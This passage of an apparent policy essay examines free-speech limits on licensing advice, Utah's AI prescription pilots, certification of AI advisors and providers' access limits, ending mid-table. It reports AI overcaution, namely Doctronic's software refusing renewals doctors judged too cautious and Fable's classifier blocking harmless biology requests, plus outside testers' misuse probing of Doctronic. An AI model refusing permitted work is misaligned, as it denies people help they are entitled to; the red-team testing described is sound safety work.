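Several other appeals courts gave less protection to what licensed professionals told their clients. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed clinics that oppose abortion to tell clients about free or cheap abortions from the state, and unlicensed ones to say they had no licence. The Court ruled five to four that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

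The Court held that "professional speech" isn't a separate category with weaker protection, but it recognised two situations in which professionals' speech gets less protection. States may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and they may regulate professional conduct even if the rules incidentally affect speech.

NIFLA revived the case of Ronald Hines, a retired and disabled Texas vet who answered pet owners' questions by email, often for free. He asked for photographs, lab results and medical records but never examined the animals. In one exchange, he told a bird's owner how to make and fit a splint. In 2013 he agreed to a $500 fine and a year's probation because he had no veterinarian-client-patient relationship (VCPR), which Texas vets must establish in person. In *Hines v. Pardue*, Willett (2024) wrote for a federal appeals court that Texas was punishing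 speech, because the state objected only to Hines telling owners what he thought, not to his reading a file or watching a video.

Texas then had to show that its rule prevented real harm. Its experts testified that examinations catch problems that owners miss, such as heart murmurs in apparently healthy cats. But one expert's review found no published reports of vets giving substandard care remotely, and neither expert could name an animal that Hines had harmed in nearly twenty years. The rule also let a vet visit the premises instead of examining the animal. The court concluded that the rule failed even intermediate scrutiny. This standard is hard to meet, because an owner whose pet dies after bad advice may never learn that the advice was wrong.

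The next case came from Colorado, which banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who treats clients only by talking with them, argued that the ban restricted what she could say. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the lower courts had reviewed the ban too leniently, and sent the case back.

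Colorado had argued that it was regulating a treatment, and that treatment is conduct. The majority answered that speech doesn't become conduct just because a state gives it another name. A law's restriction on speech is merely incidental in two situations. One is when the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, such as promoting the sale of contraband. The other is when the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops a protester from burning a flag.

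A recommendation to spray almonds with a registered miticide seems to fit neither description. The spraying is lawful, and whether the adviser needs a licence depends on what the adviser says. California probably can't defend its licensing requirement just by calling pest control advice a professional practice.

But Colorado's law was unusually vulnerable because it let counsellors express one view but not the opposite one. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law on medical speech that didn't favour a viewpoint would raise a harder question. Licensing laws usually don't favour one, since they require knowledge rather than a particular opinion. CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban* quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's warning, in dissent, that treatments given through speech might become "effectively unregulatable".

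### Licences in the lower courts

Jackson's fear hasn't come true for doctors so far. Two specialists from Massachusetts and Pennsylvania wanted to advise patients in New Jersey by video without a New Jersey licence. Writing for a federal appeals court in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*, Hardiman (2026) found that their advice was speech and that the licence requirement restricted it based on its content. That would normally mean strict scrutiny, but he found that the long history of medical licensing justified a less strict test. Henry VIII gave London's physicians a charter to license their profession in 1518, when they mostly observed, talked and prescribed. By 1898, every American state required a licence.

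Hardiman acknowledges that this history isn't continuous, because most states with early licensing laws repealed them in the 19th century. The law then passed intermediate scrutiny largely because it burdened these two doctors so little. They put the cost at $550 and the average wait at three months. Unlicensed people can also discuss medicine in public, as long as they don't diagnose or advise individual patients. White's distinction between personal and general advice therefore still applies, at least to doctors.

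Counselling licences have had mixed results in court. Elizabeth Brokamp, a counsellor licensed in Virginia, wanted to counsel clients remotely in New York and Washington, D.C. She lost her New York case in 2023, when a federal appeals court held that the state's licence requirement depended on a conversation's purpose, not its content. The court also had legislative findings about the harm that untrained counsellors can do.

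Brokamp won in Washington in June 2026. In *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found no evidence that unlicensed counsellors had harmed people in the city. When the city adopted the licensing requirement, its own officials had testified that there was no demonstrated need for it. The city would also have accepted Brokamp's Virginia licence if Virginia had recognised the city's licences, a condition unrelated to her competence.

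The case is on appeal, according to Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026). Brokamp's lawyers at the Institute for Justice, a libertarian firm, argue that the First Amendment forbids mandatory licences for any occupation that consists of speech, including law. The Colorado ruling and her own victory are both much narrower.

### A book or a consultation?

Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher wasn't liable. Product liability law covered the physical book, not the ideas in it, and the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

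The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to work as designed.

An AI advisor can resemble any of these. Its explanation of how mites spread is like a page from a book, and its calculation of how much miticide 40 acres will need is more like a compass. When it uses a grower's crop, pest and location to name a product, it is giving something close to a consultation. A reader of the encyclopedia had to apply the general description to the mushroom in the basket, whereas Wu's app applied its information to his sesame field for him and made a mistake in doing so.

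A book's errors are also easier to find because every copy contains the same text, so a reviewer or another reader can warn the public. Often only one user sees a chatbot's answer. A chatbot's recommendation seems closer to a professional consultation than to a book, although no professional has considered the user's case and White's idea of a personal relationship doesn't fit software well.

### Is an AI advisor's answer speech at all?

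In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known case on this question, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company compared her claim to suits over an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons and Dragons, according to Courthouse News. The mother argued that AI output isn't speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate. Her lawyers cited an earlier case about a talking cat, described in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

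In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in the lawsuit against Character Technologies proceed. According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. FIRE, a free-speech group, considers her First Amendment analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling.

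Other decisions don't settle the question either. The ABA Journal reported that a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had embezzled money, but that was a defamation case. In August 2026, a California judge refused to block a law on personalised social media feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge considered such feeds a "mirror" of users' interests and not speech. That reasoning is harder to apply to a spraying plan, because a farmer who asks what to spray doesn't already know the answer.

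Users' right to receive information may matter more than any right of the software or its developer. A grower wants sound advice about mites whether a person or a program wrote it. If courts fully protect that interest, a ban on AI recommendations could face much the same scrutiny as a ban on human ones. If they don't, and also decide that AI output isn't speech, a state could stop an AI advisor from giving the kind of advice that Texas couldn't stop Hines from emailing.

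### Which rules look safest?

Rules about prescriptions are probably the most secure, because a prescription authorises the release of a drug as well as conveying a message. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said its decision didn't call into question the licensing of people who prescribe medicine. A state could therefore refuse to recognise prescriptions written by software, or require a signed prescription before a dealer sells a pesticide, as Quebec does. Either rule would leave an AI advisor free to discuss the product.

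Bans on false claims to hold a licence also look constitutional. Brokamp didn't challenge the city's separate ban on unlicensed people calling themselves licensed professional counsellors. Such claims come close to fraud, which the First Amendment has traditionally not protected. The same reasoning supports state laws against AI posing as a professional, if the laws cover only misleading claims.

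Rules that require short, factual disclosures are fairly safe from free-speech challenges. In NIFLA, the notice for unlicensed centres failed partly because a billboard with a two-word slogan could have had to carry a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages, and partly because California had shown only a hypothetical need for it. A rule requiring one sentence to tell growers that a recommendation comes from software and that they must check the label would be much easier to defend.

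Restrictions on advice alone are the most open to a free speech challenge, and the risk varies with the subject. Medical licensing is centuries old, but California's pest control adviser licence appears to date from the early 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court thought that counselling licences, which began in 1976, were too recent to establish a tradition. California would probably need evidence that bad pesticide advice causes harm and that licensing reduces that harm, but there is little evidence that licensing does. A challenger could also ask why the licence exempts university staff and advice on home-use products.

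For AI advisors, a state could at least point to documented errors, including wrong doses and Wu's ruined crop. Willett notes that evidence may come from other places. But a licence that software can't obtain is effectively a ban, which burdens far more speech than New Jersey's $550 fee. A state would have a stronger case if it offered AI advisors a realistic way to qualify.

Whether the recommended use is lawful also matters. A ban on recommending an illegal use, such as an unregistered miticide on melons, might count as a restriction on speech tied to unlawful conduct, but a ban on telling patients about lawful off-label uses would be harder to justify. Even for illegal uses, *Conant* suggests a state must distinguish discussing an act from intending to help someone commit it.

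### How European law weighs the same interests

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but it expressly allows restrictions that are set out in law and "necessary in a democratic society" to protect health. Judges applying Article 10 ask whether the restriction is proportionate, without first choosing a level of scrutiny as American courts do.

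Protecting health doesn't justify every restriction on speech. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a researcher whom Swiss courts had forbidden to say that food from microwave ovens was dangerous. The court generally gives governments more freedom to regulate commercial speech, but he was contributing to a public debate. Germany's certificate for plant protection advisors would therefore probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing criticism of a pesticide. A company that couldn't get a certificate for its AI advisor might have a stronger case under the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects separately.

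## Should an AI advisor be certified like a human one?

Certification would let AI advisors make recommendations legally and let regulators withdraw that permission. Utah is testing a similar approach with software that renews prescriptions. The early results are good but too few to show that the software is safe on its own, and the developer can change the software after doctors have checked it.

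### Three proposals for licensing software

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues have proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors. A system would gain autonomy in stages and could lose its licence if it performed badly. The proposal also includes digital equivalents of medical boards. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Bressman argued that Utah had already in effect given "something that is not human a medical license".

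The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would change the federal rule that only a licensed practitioner may order a prescription drug. AI would count as a practitioner if state law authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the software. Either a state or the FDA could therefore prevent AI from prescribing in that state. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

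Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a think tank's model bill for state legislatures, would license the company that runs the software, which avoids the question of whether a program can be a "person". Each licence would state how much the system may do without a human, and none would cover controlled drugs. New licences would normally be provisional for at least two years, after which the company would have to show that its system performed at least as well as a prudent human professional.

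The model bill also deals with sales incentives, which professional examinations mostly ignore. It bans advertising during a consultation. A company may not set up its software to favour an affiliated pharmacy or manufacturer unless the patient gains something, such as a lower price. The state could audit the software's recommendations, and an unusually high share for an affiliate would count as evidence of steering unless the company could explain it.

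But the bill makes it easier to grant a licence than to limit one. If the regulator misses a 90-day deadline (120 days in some cases), the applicant automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days if it swears that it meets the minimum requirements. A backlog at the regulator is a poor reason to let software prescribe. Any new rule that materially restricted these systems would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board. Limits on patient numbers also wouldn't apply to people in areas short of health professionals if a doctor supported their request. Most of Utah's counties have areas short of primary care doctors, so a limit there might not hold numbers down for long.

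### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah announced the first state-approved programme for AI prescription renewals in January 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The programme uses a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that relaxes named rules for one company's AI product for a limited time. The state and the company, Doctronic, signed it in October 2025, and it appears on the state's website as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

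As long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, the state won't enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against these renewals. The contract is expressly not an endorsement, so it gives patients less assurance than a certificate would. It lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay on a personal website, describes the service as still open in November 2026, so the state has presumably extended the contract.

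A patient pays $4, proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy, marked as coming from AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

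The list of about 190 drugs includes propranolol and other beta-blockers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. According to a policy memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), it excludes controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

Doctors' supervision decreases in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
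2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the software passed to a doctor.

Accounts differ on whether the first 250 are counted for each drug class or in total. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the requirement as 250 renewals for each class of drug, and Nonalgorithmic also describes 250 for each group. But the signed contract refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", which means 250 in total. The drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 renewals in each would come to at least 2,250. The state can amend the plan in writing, so practice may have changed.

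The contract also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass marks. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the state must approve a company's safety benchmarks and that it publishes them in the contract. But a reader of Doctronic's contract can't tell whether doctors agreeing with the software 85% of the time would be enough to move to the next phase. By contrast, people applying to become pest control advisers in California know that the pass mark is 70%.

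### What the first results show

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months of the pilot. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the software declined to renew, doctors thought it was right 69% of the time and too cautious the other 31%. For every 100 requests, these rates work out roughly as follows:

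| Software's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed or wanted more information |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | 6 |
| Don't renew | 19 | 9 |

Doctronic prefers to quote a higher figure, 97% agreement. For that figure, a second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information before approving a renewal, and a case counted as agreement if either doctor approved. Cases where the first doctor agreed with the software apparently got no second review, so the extra review could only raise the score, which makes 91% the fairer measure.

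Both figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each renewal on the information that the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, or the patient forgot to mention one, the doctor and the software could make the same mistake. The American College of Physicians has told the medical board that agreement rates alone don't show the tool is safe to use independently. A doctor could catch this kind of error by interviewing some of the patients separately, without seeing the software's notes. In March, the opinion article *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the plan for not including an independent review. The state has since started one.

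About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that firm blocks stopped the software from supplying controlled drugs. This is somewhat reassuring, but prescription rules exist partly because some people seek drugs they shouldn't have, and those people are not typical users.

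The service has also been smaller than the publicity suggests. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter, according to company data that the radio station KUER published in October. This is far below the 72% in the May results, but the two figures may not be comparable, since a request can fail before the software makes a recommendation, for example because it can't read the label.

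### The medical board asks Utah to stop

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter on April 20, 2026 calling for the programme's immediate suspension. They had learned of the programme only after it was running. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, and that someone should check for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

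The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. This was a good answer about phase one, but it did less to address the board's main worry, which was what would happen once doctors stopped approving each renewal. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

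In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed a related complaint that the software sees which drugs a patient collected but not the patient's medical record. The office acknowledged that the record matters most for long-term illness, which the programme treats. But it noted that doctors often renew prescriptions with little review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give some emergency refills without asking a doctor. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring a record could exclude many of the people who most need the service. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records, or offer a free video appointment, but not require either.

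The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and adding checks for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. Patients on chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill, although the list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine tests. The office made these proposals after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the list, which the office's own experts had already reviewed. Any body that certifies AI prescribers will probably need specialists in each group of drugs, as well as people who understand software.

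### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has since approved more pilots, including one with Legion Health, an online psychiatry company. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a pharmacist's objection that Doctronic's software, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug.

In September 2026, Utah went further and let software issue first prescriptions. Adults can use an app from Nolla Health to get creams and other topical treatments for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The software chooses from preapproved treatments based on photographs of the patient's face and the patient's answers to set questions. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a doctor reviews prescriptions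 daily after the software issues them, and later checks cover a weekly sample. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

Nolla's software must diagnose the patient's skin condition, whereas a renewal relies on a diagnosis that a human has already made. Utah has limited the risk by choosing a condition where a mistake usually causes a rash or a few wasted weeks. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but this figure has the same weakness as Doctronic's.

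Federal law could still stop either programme. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Software that reads facial images and treats patients directly looks like a medical device, and federal law requires a licensed practitioner for prescription drugs. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That could change under new leadership, which is a risk for any company relying on it.

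### How much can 250 cases prove?

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 1.2%, the chance of finding none in 250 renewals would be 0.988^250, or about 5%. So this result makes rates above 1.2% unlikely, but it doesn't rule out 1%, which would mean 100 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. The table shows the highest error rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, after different numbers of renewals with no serious errors.

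| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% |
| 1,650 | 0.18% |

The last row matches the rate of severe errors that Tony Avery's team found in English general practice, about 1 in 550 prescription items. Doctronic's first two phases together would therefore be too small to show that its software does as well as those doctors, even if nothing went wrong. This isn't a reason to refuse a trial, since new doctors don't have to write 1,650 perfect prescriptions either. But mistakes by software that a whole state can use affect far more patients than a new doctor's mistakes do.

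These calculations also treat all renewals alike. The 250 patients are spread over about 190 drugs, an average of fewer than two per drug, and a clean record with antihistamines is little evidence of safety with blood thinners. Counting 250 patients for each drug class would be a much better test.

The number of cases doctors review in phase two matters just as much. The contract requires them to review all 1,000, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10%. If the error rate is 0.5%, 1,000 renewals will contain about five errors. Doctors who check every case will almost certainly see at least one, but a random sample of 100 will contain no errors 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

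With 1,000 renewals a month, checking a 10% sample each month for five months would have a 92% chance of including at least one error, but by then the software would have made about 25 errors. Doctronic has completed far fewer renewals, fewer than 600 in nine months, so a sample of 5–10% would mean checking three to seven cases a month. It would make more sense to review every blood thinner renewal and only a few of the antihistamine renewals.

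### Exams, clearances and shared errors

The best argument for certification is that regulators can test software far more thoroughly than they can test people. A human candidate answers a few hundred questions once. An AI advisor can answer 10,000, including some about rare emergencies, and repeat each one several times to show whether its answers are consistent. An examiner could also give a seller's AI advisor the same case twice, changing only which products the seller has in stock. If the recommendation changed to match the stock, the examiner would have found a sales bias that no human candidate would reveal in an exam. A realistic test would also make a licensing law easier to defend against a free-speech challenge.

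Existing licensing exams are not suitable for certifying AI advisors. They sample a small part of what a professional needs to know, which works reasonably well for people who also have a degree and supervised experience. The models in Chen and colleagues' hospital test often failed to choose the right medicines despite high scores on licensing exams. Published exam questions may also have been in a model's training data. An exam for AI would need unpublished cases, some of them with essential facts missing, to test whether the system asks for them.

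FDA clearance doesn't fill this gap. A device maker typically gets clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market for the same purpose. That might establish that software calculates a dose correctly, but not that it would detect when a patient no longer needs the drug. Yet the Cicero Institute's bill would make software with FDA clearance for a particular use automatically eligible for a licence for that use. The Healthy Technology Act would leave any further test of the software's judgement to each state.

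Certification could also make shared errors worse by steering more patients to the same few systems. Several certified products might run on the same model, so a patient who sought a second opinion could get the same opinion again. Suspending the system would stop the error everywhere but cut off every patient who relied on it. The Cicero Institute would require companies to have a plan for suspensions, including the transfer of patient records within 72 hours.

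### What happens when the model changes?

Unlike a doctor who has passed an exam, an AI advisor may be a different system a month later. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found many of its refusals too cautious. That might well help patients, but it would also make the software less cautious than the version the doctors reviewed. The contract doesn't require Doctronic to return to phase one after a change.

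The Cicero Institute's bill would partly solve this. Companies would have to keep a record of every version for two years so that an investigator could rerun an old case. They would also have to report on performance every year, and the state could suspend a licence if the results got worse. But the record-keeping rule exempts parts that the company can't inspect, such as another developer's large language model, which often does most of the reasoning. If that developer withdraws the old version, nobody can rerun the case. The bill also doesn't expressly require a new test after an update, so a worse version could treat patients for months before the next annual report.

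Repeating the whole certification after every update would be safe but impractical, and it would discourage companies from fixing known errors. A certificate could instead cover one named version and set out what each kind of change requires. Correcting a drug's name might need only a notice to the regulator. For a change to the model or its instructions, the regulator could run the old and new versions on the same 5,000 unpublished cases and have doctors review those where the answers differ. If the versions disagreed on 2% of cases, doctors would have 100 to read, which would take perhaps a few days. A small set of cases in which both versions were known to be right would also need checking, in case the examiners had missed something. After a complete change of model, doctors should probably go back to approving renewals in advance for a while.

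Possible future rules in State of Utah slides include a "digital residency", in which the state would monitor a newly trained system, and oversight for as long as the system is in use. The Doctronic contract includes neither, and the state is already looking for help to evaluate about 40 more proposals. Its evaluation method will have to be cheap enough to repeat for each one whenever its developer releases an update.

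### What would a pesticide test examine?

No state appears to have designed a certificate for AI that recommends pesticides. California's adviser exams would be a start. They test weeds, insects and plant diseases separately, so a developer could seek approval in one category at a time. But an AI advisor could pass every exam and still make a bad recommendation, such as spraying sesame with fomesafen from a drone.

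A better test would use whole cases like the almond orchard's. The system would get a crop, a county and some photographs, and would have to ask for whatever else it needed, such as mite counts, the harvest date and what grows next door. Examiners would check the product, rate and intervals against the current label. Some cases should involve no pest, such as one where the leaves are yellow because an irrigation line is broken. Others would have a few mites and plenty of predators, and the right advice would be to wait. An advisor that recommended spraying in every case should fail, even if each product and dose was legal.

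Utah's approach would be harder to copy on farms. Utah began with prescription renewals because a doctor had already chosen the drug. The equivalent on a farm would be repeating last year's spray, a habit a good adviser should question. Nolla's pilot is a closer model. A state could begin with one pest on one crop and have a licensed adviser visit the field and approve the first few hundred recommendations. The adviser should write down their own recommendation before seeing the software's, so that the software doesn't influence it.

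Even then, the results would come slowly. A patient on the wrong drug may feel ill within days, but a grower might not learn that a spray was unnecessary until harvest, if at all. Neighbours exposed to drift may not know which field it came from. One mild season would also show little about how the advisor would perform in a drought. A provisional certificate for pesticide advice would probably have to last several growing seasons, during which the developer would want to update the model many times.

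## Should AI systems limit who gets recommendations on hazardous substances?

A certificate for AI advisors could take years to design and earn. Domain gating is quicker because a provider (the company that runs the model) can decide for itself which substances its system will discuss and with whom. A company's own limits also don't raise the First Amendment problem that a state would face if it imposed them by law. OpenAI, Anthropic and some makers of medical tools already set such limits, but they seem to have had medicine and weapons in mind, and the limits often don't cover pesticides or animal drugs.

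### Four ways to set a limit

The simplest limit is to refuse to recommend a whole class of substances to anyone. Doctronic's software in Utah, for example, can't renew prescriptions for controlled drugs. A blanket refusal protects privacy because the provider doesn't need to know anything about the user, but a poisons specialist gets the same refusal as a teenager.

A provider can also limit its answers to people who prove that they belong to a profession. This keeps the advice available to those most likely to notice a mistake. A crop technician would probably have known that fomesafen can harm sesame, while Wu had no reason to doubt the advice.

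Under a third arrangement, anyone may ask, but a professional must approve the recommendation before the user sees it. Agricultural officers do this for an AI advisor in Ghana. The farmer needs no licence, but somebody has to pay the officer, and pests can spread while the farmer waits for approval.

Finally, a provider can limit answers by place. Under the terms of use for OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, the content applies only to the United States and to drugs legally available there, and the company may restrict access for any person or area (OpenEvidence, 2025). These terms were last updated in May 2025. The right answer can depend on where the field is, as the differing rules on atrazine show, but a phone's location shows only where the user is, and the user may not be at the field.

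### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners.

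The October 2025 version banned the "provision" of such advice, which some readers could have taken as a ban on asking for it. The law firm Baker Donelson explained in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask the model medical and legal questions. The new wording is clearer because it refers to offering a tool, which someone asking about their own rash isn't doing.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists 11 high-risk areas, including medicine, law, credit and housing. The medical entry covers recommending, starting, stopping or adjusting a medication, including its dose. A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The business must also tell the recipient that AI produced the advice. General information is exempt if it isn't applied to the individual's circumstances, much as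 California exempts general information about pesticides.

The two policies would treat the same products differently:

| Product built on the company's model | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| App that tells patients what dose to take | Needs a licensed professional's involvement | Needs a qualified person's review and disclosure of AI use |
| App that tells dog owners what dose to give | Needs a vet's involvement where the law reserves such advice for vets | Not on the high-risk list |
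| App that tells California growers what to spray | Probably needs a licensed adviser's involvement | Not on the high-risk list |
| The same app in a state that doesn't license pesticide advice | No professional needed | Not on the high-risk list |

OpenAI's rule covers only what licensing law covers. Anthropic's list doesn't depend on licensing law, but it leaves out pesticides and animal medicines, perhaps because the company was thinking of decisions about individual people. If a model's output steers a drone near people or releases hazardous chemicals without human approval, Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to watch the equipment and stop it. Anthropic's rules might have required a supervisor for a drone that sprayed Wu's sesame under a model's control, but they would not have required a reviewer for the spraying plan that Wu read and carried out himself.

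Both policies also have a gap in medicine. A start-up that builds a dosing app on OpenAI's model has to involve a professional, but a patient can ask ChatGPT the same question without one, at much the same risk. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes terms like OpenAI's as a way to shift liability to users, which would explain why the terms focus on what customers do.

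Neither policy limits how many recommendations one professional may approve in an hour. At Done, some clinicians signed a prescription every 30 seconds. The word "meaningfully" should rule out that pace, but a numerical limit would be easier to check.

### Checking a professional's registration

American medicine has a convenient way to check who is asking. Health providers have a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number used mainly for billing. OpenEvidence requires one to open an account, and nobody can search the tool without an account, according to Mayo Clinic's *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?*

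OpenAI launched a free version of ChatGPT for clinicians on April 22, 2026, first in the United States and later in other countries, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Treats Healthcare With New ChatGPT for Clinicians*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* says users need a National Provider Identifier (NPI) and a licence that an outside company can verify. The licence check matters because an NPI identifies a provider but doesn't prove that their licence is current.

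Doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists can sign up for OpenAI's tool, but vets can't. Prescribing powers differ among the eligible professions, and for nurse practitioners they also differ between some states. The check therefore confirms that a user is a clinician, but not that they may prescribe a particular drug to a particular patient.

A similar check for pesticides would take more work. Each state keeps its own list of certified applicators, so a crop app would need up-to-date records from every state where it has users. It would also have to distinguish a certificate to apply a product from a licence to recommend one.

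Requiring professional credentials can shut out people who should be examining the tool. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who couldn't assess OpenEvidence's sources or the precision of its searches because she has no National Provider Identifier (NPI). The same page summarises a study in which general-purpose frontier models outperformed specialised clinical AI tools in all three evaluations. A tool reserved for doctors may therefore be no better than one open to everyone, and outsiders will find it harder to tell if they can't use it. Providers could easily fix this by giving librarians, researchers and regulators their own accounts.

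### One model in two versions

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Both cost the same, so organisations don't pay extra for fewer limits.

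Location has also affected access. Mythos 5, an earlier version, was unavailable for a time. After export controls were lifted, Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations with the US government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Fable's biology limits rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and answers. Anthropic writes rules for what content is allowed and what is restricted, then trains the classifiers on examples based on those rules. When a classifier flags a restricted request, the system sends it to a less capable model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. The user still gets an answer, but the less capable model would be less help to someone making a biological weapon.

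Claude Fable 5's classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. At launch, that margin covered almost all of biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests stopped some users' sessions mid-task, and that the blocking became a running joke. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now usually get through, but Anthropic still reroutes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

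Sending questions about hazardous substances to a weaker model suits weapons better than pesticides. With weapons, Anthropic worries that a good answer will help someone do harm on purpose, so giving a worse answer makes sense. When a grower asks how to use a miticide safely, the danger is that the answer will be wrong, and a weaker model could increase that risk. Where honest mistakes are the concern, the system should ask for missing facts or send the case to a human expert.

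### Who would be told what?

The table below shows one way to combine these limits. It uses American rules and includes one pesticide and one drug at each of three levels of restriction. Miticide X is fictional. Everyone would get emergency advice about every substance.

| Substance | Member of the public | Certified user, or patient with a prescription | Licensed recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
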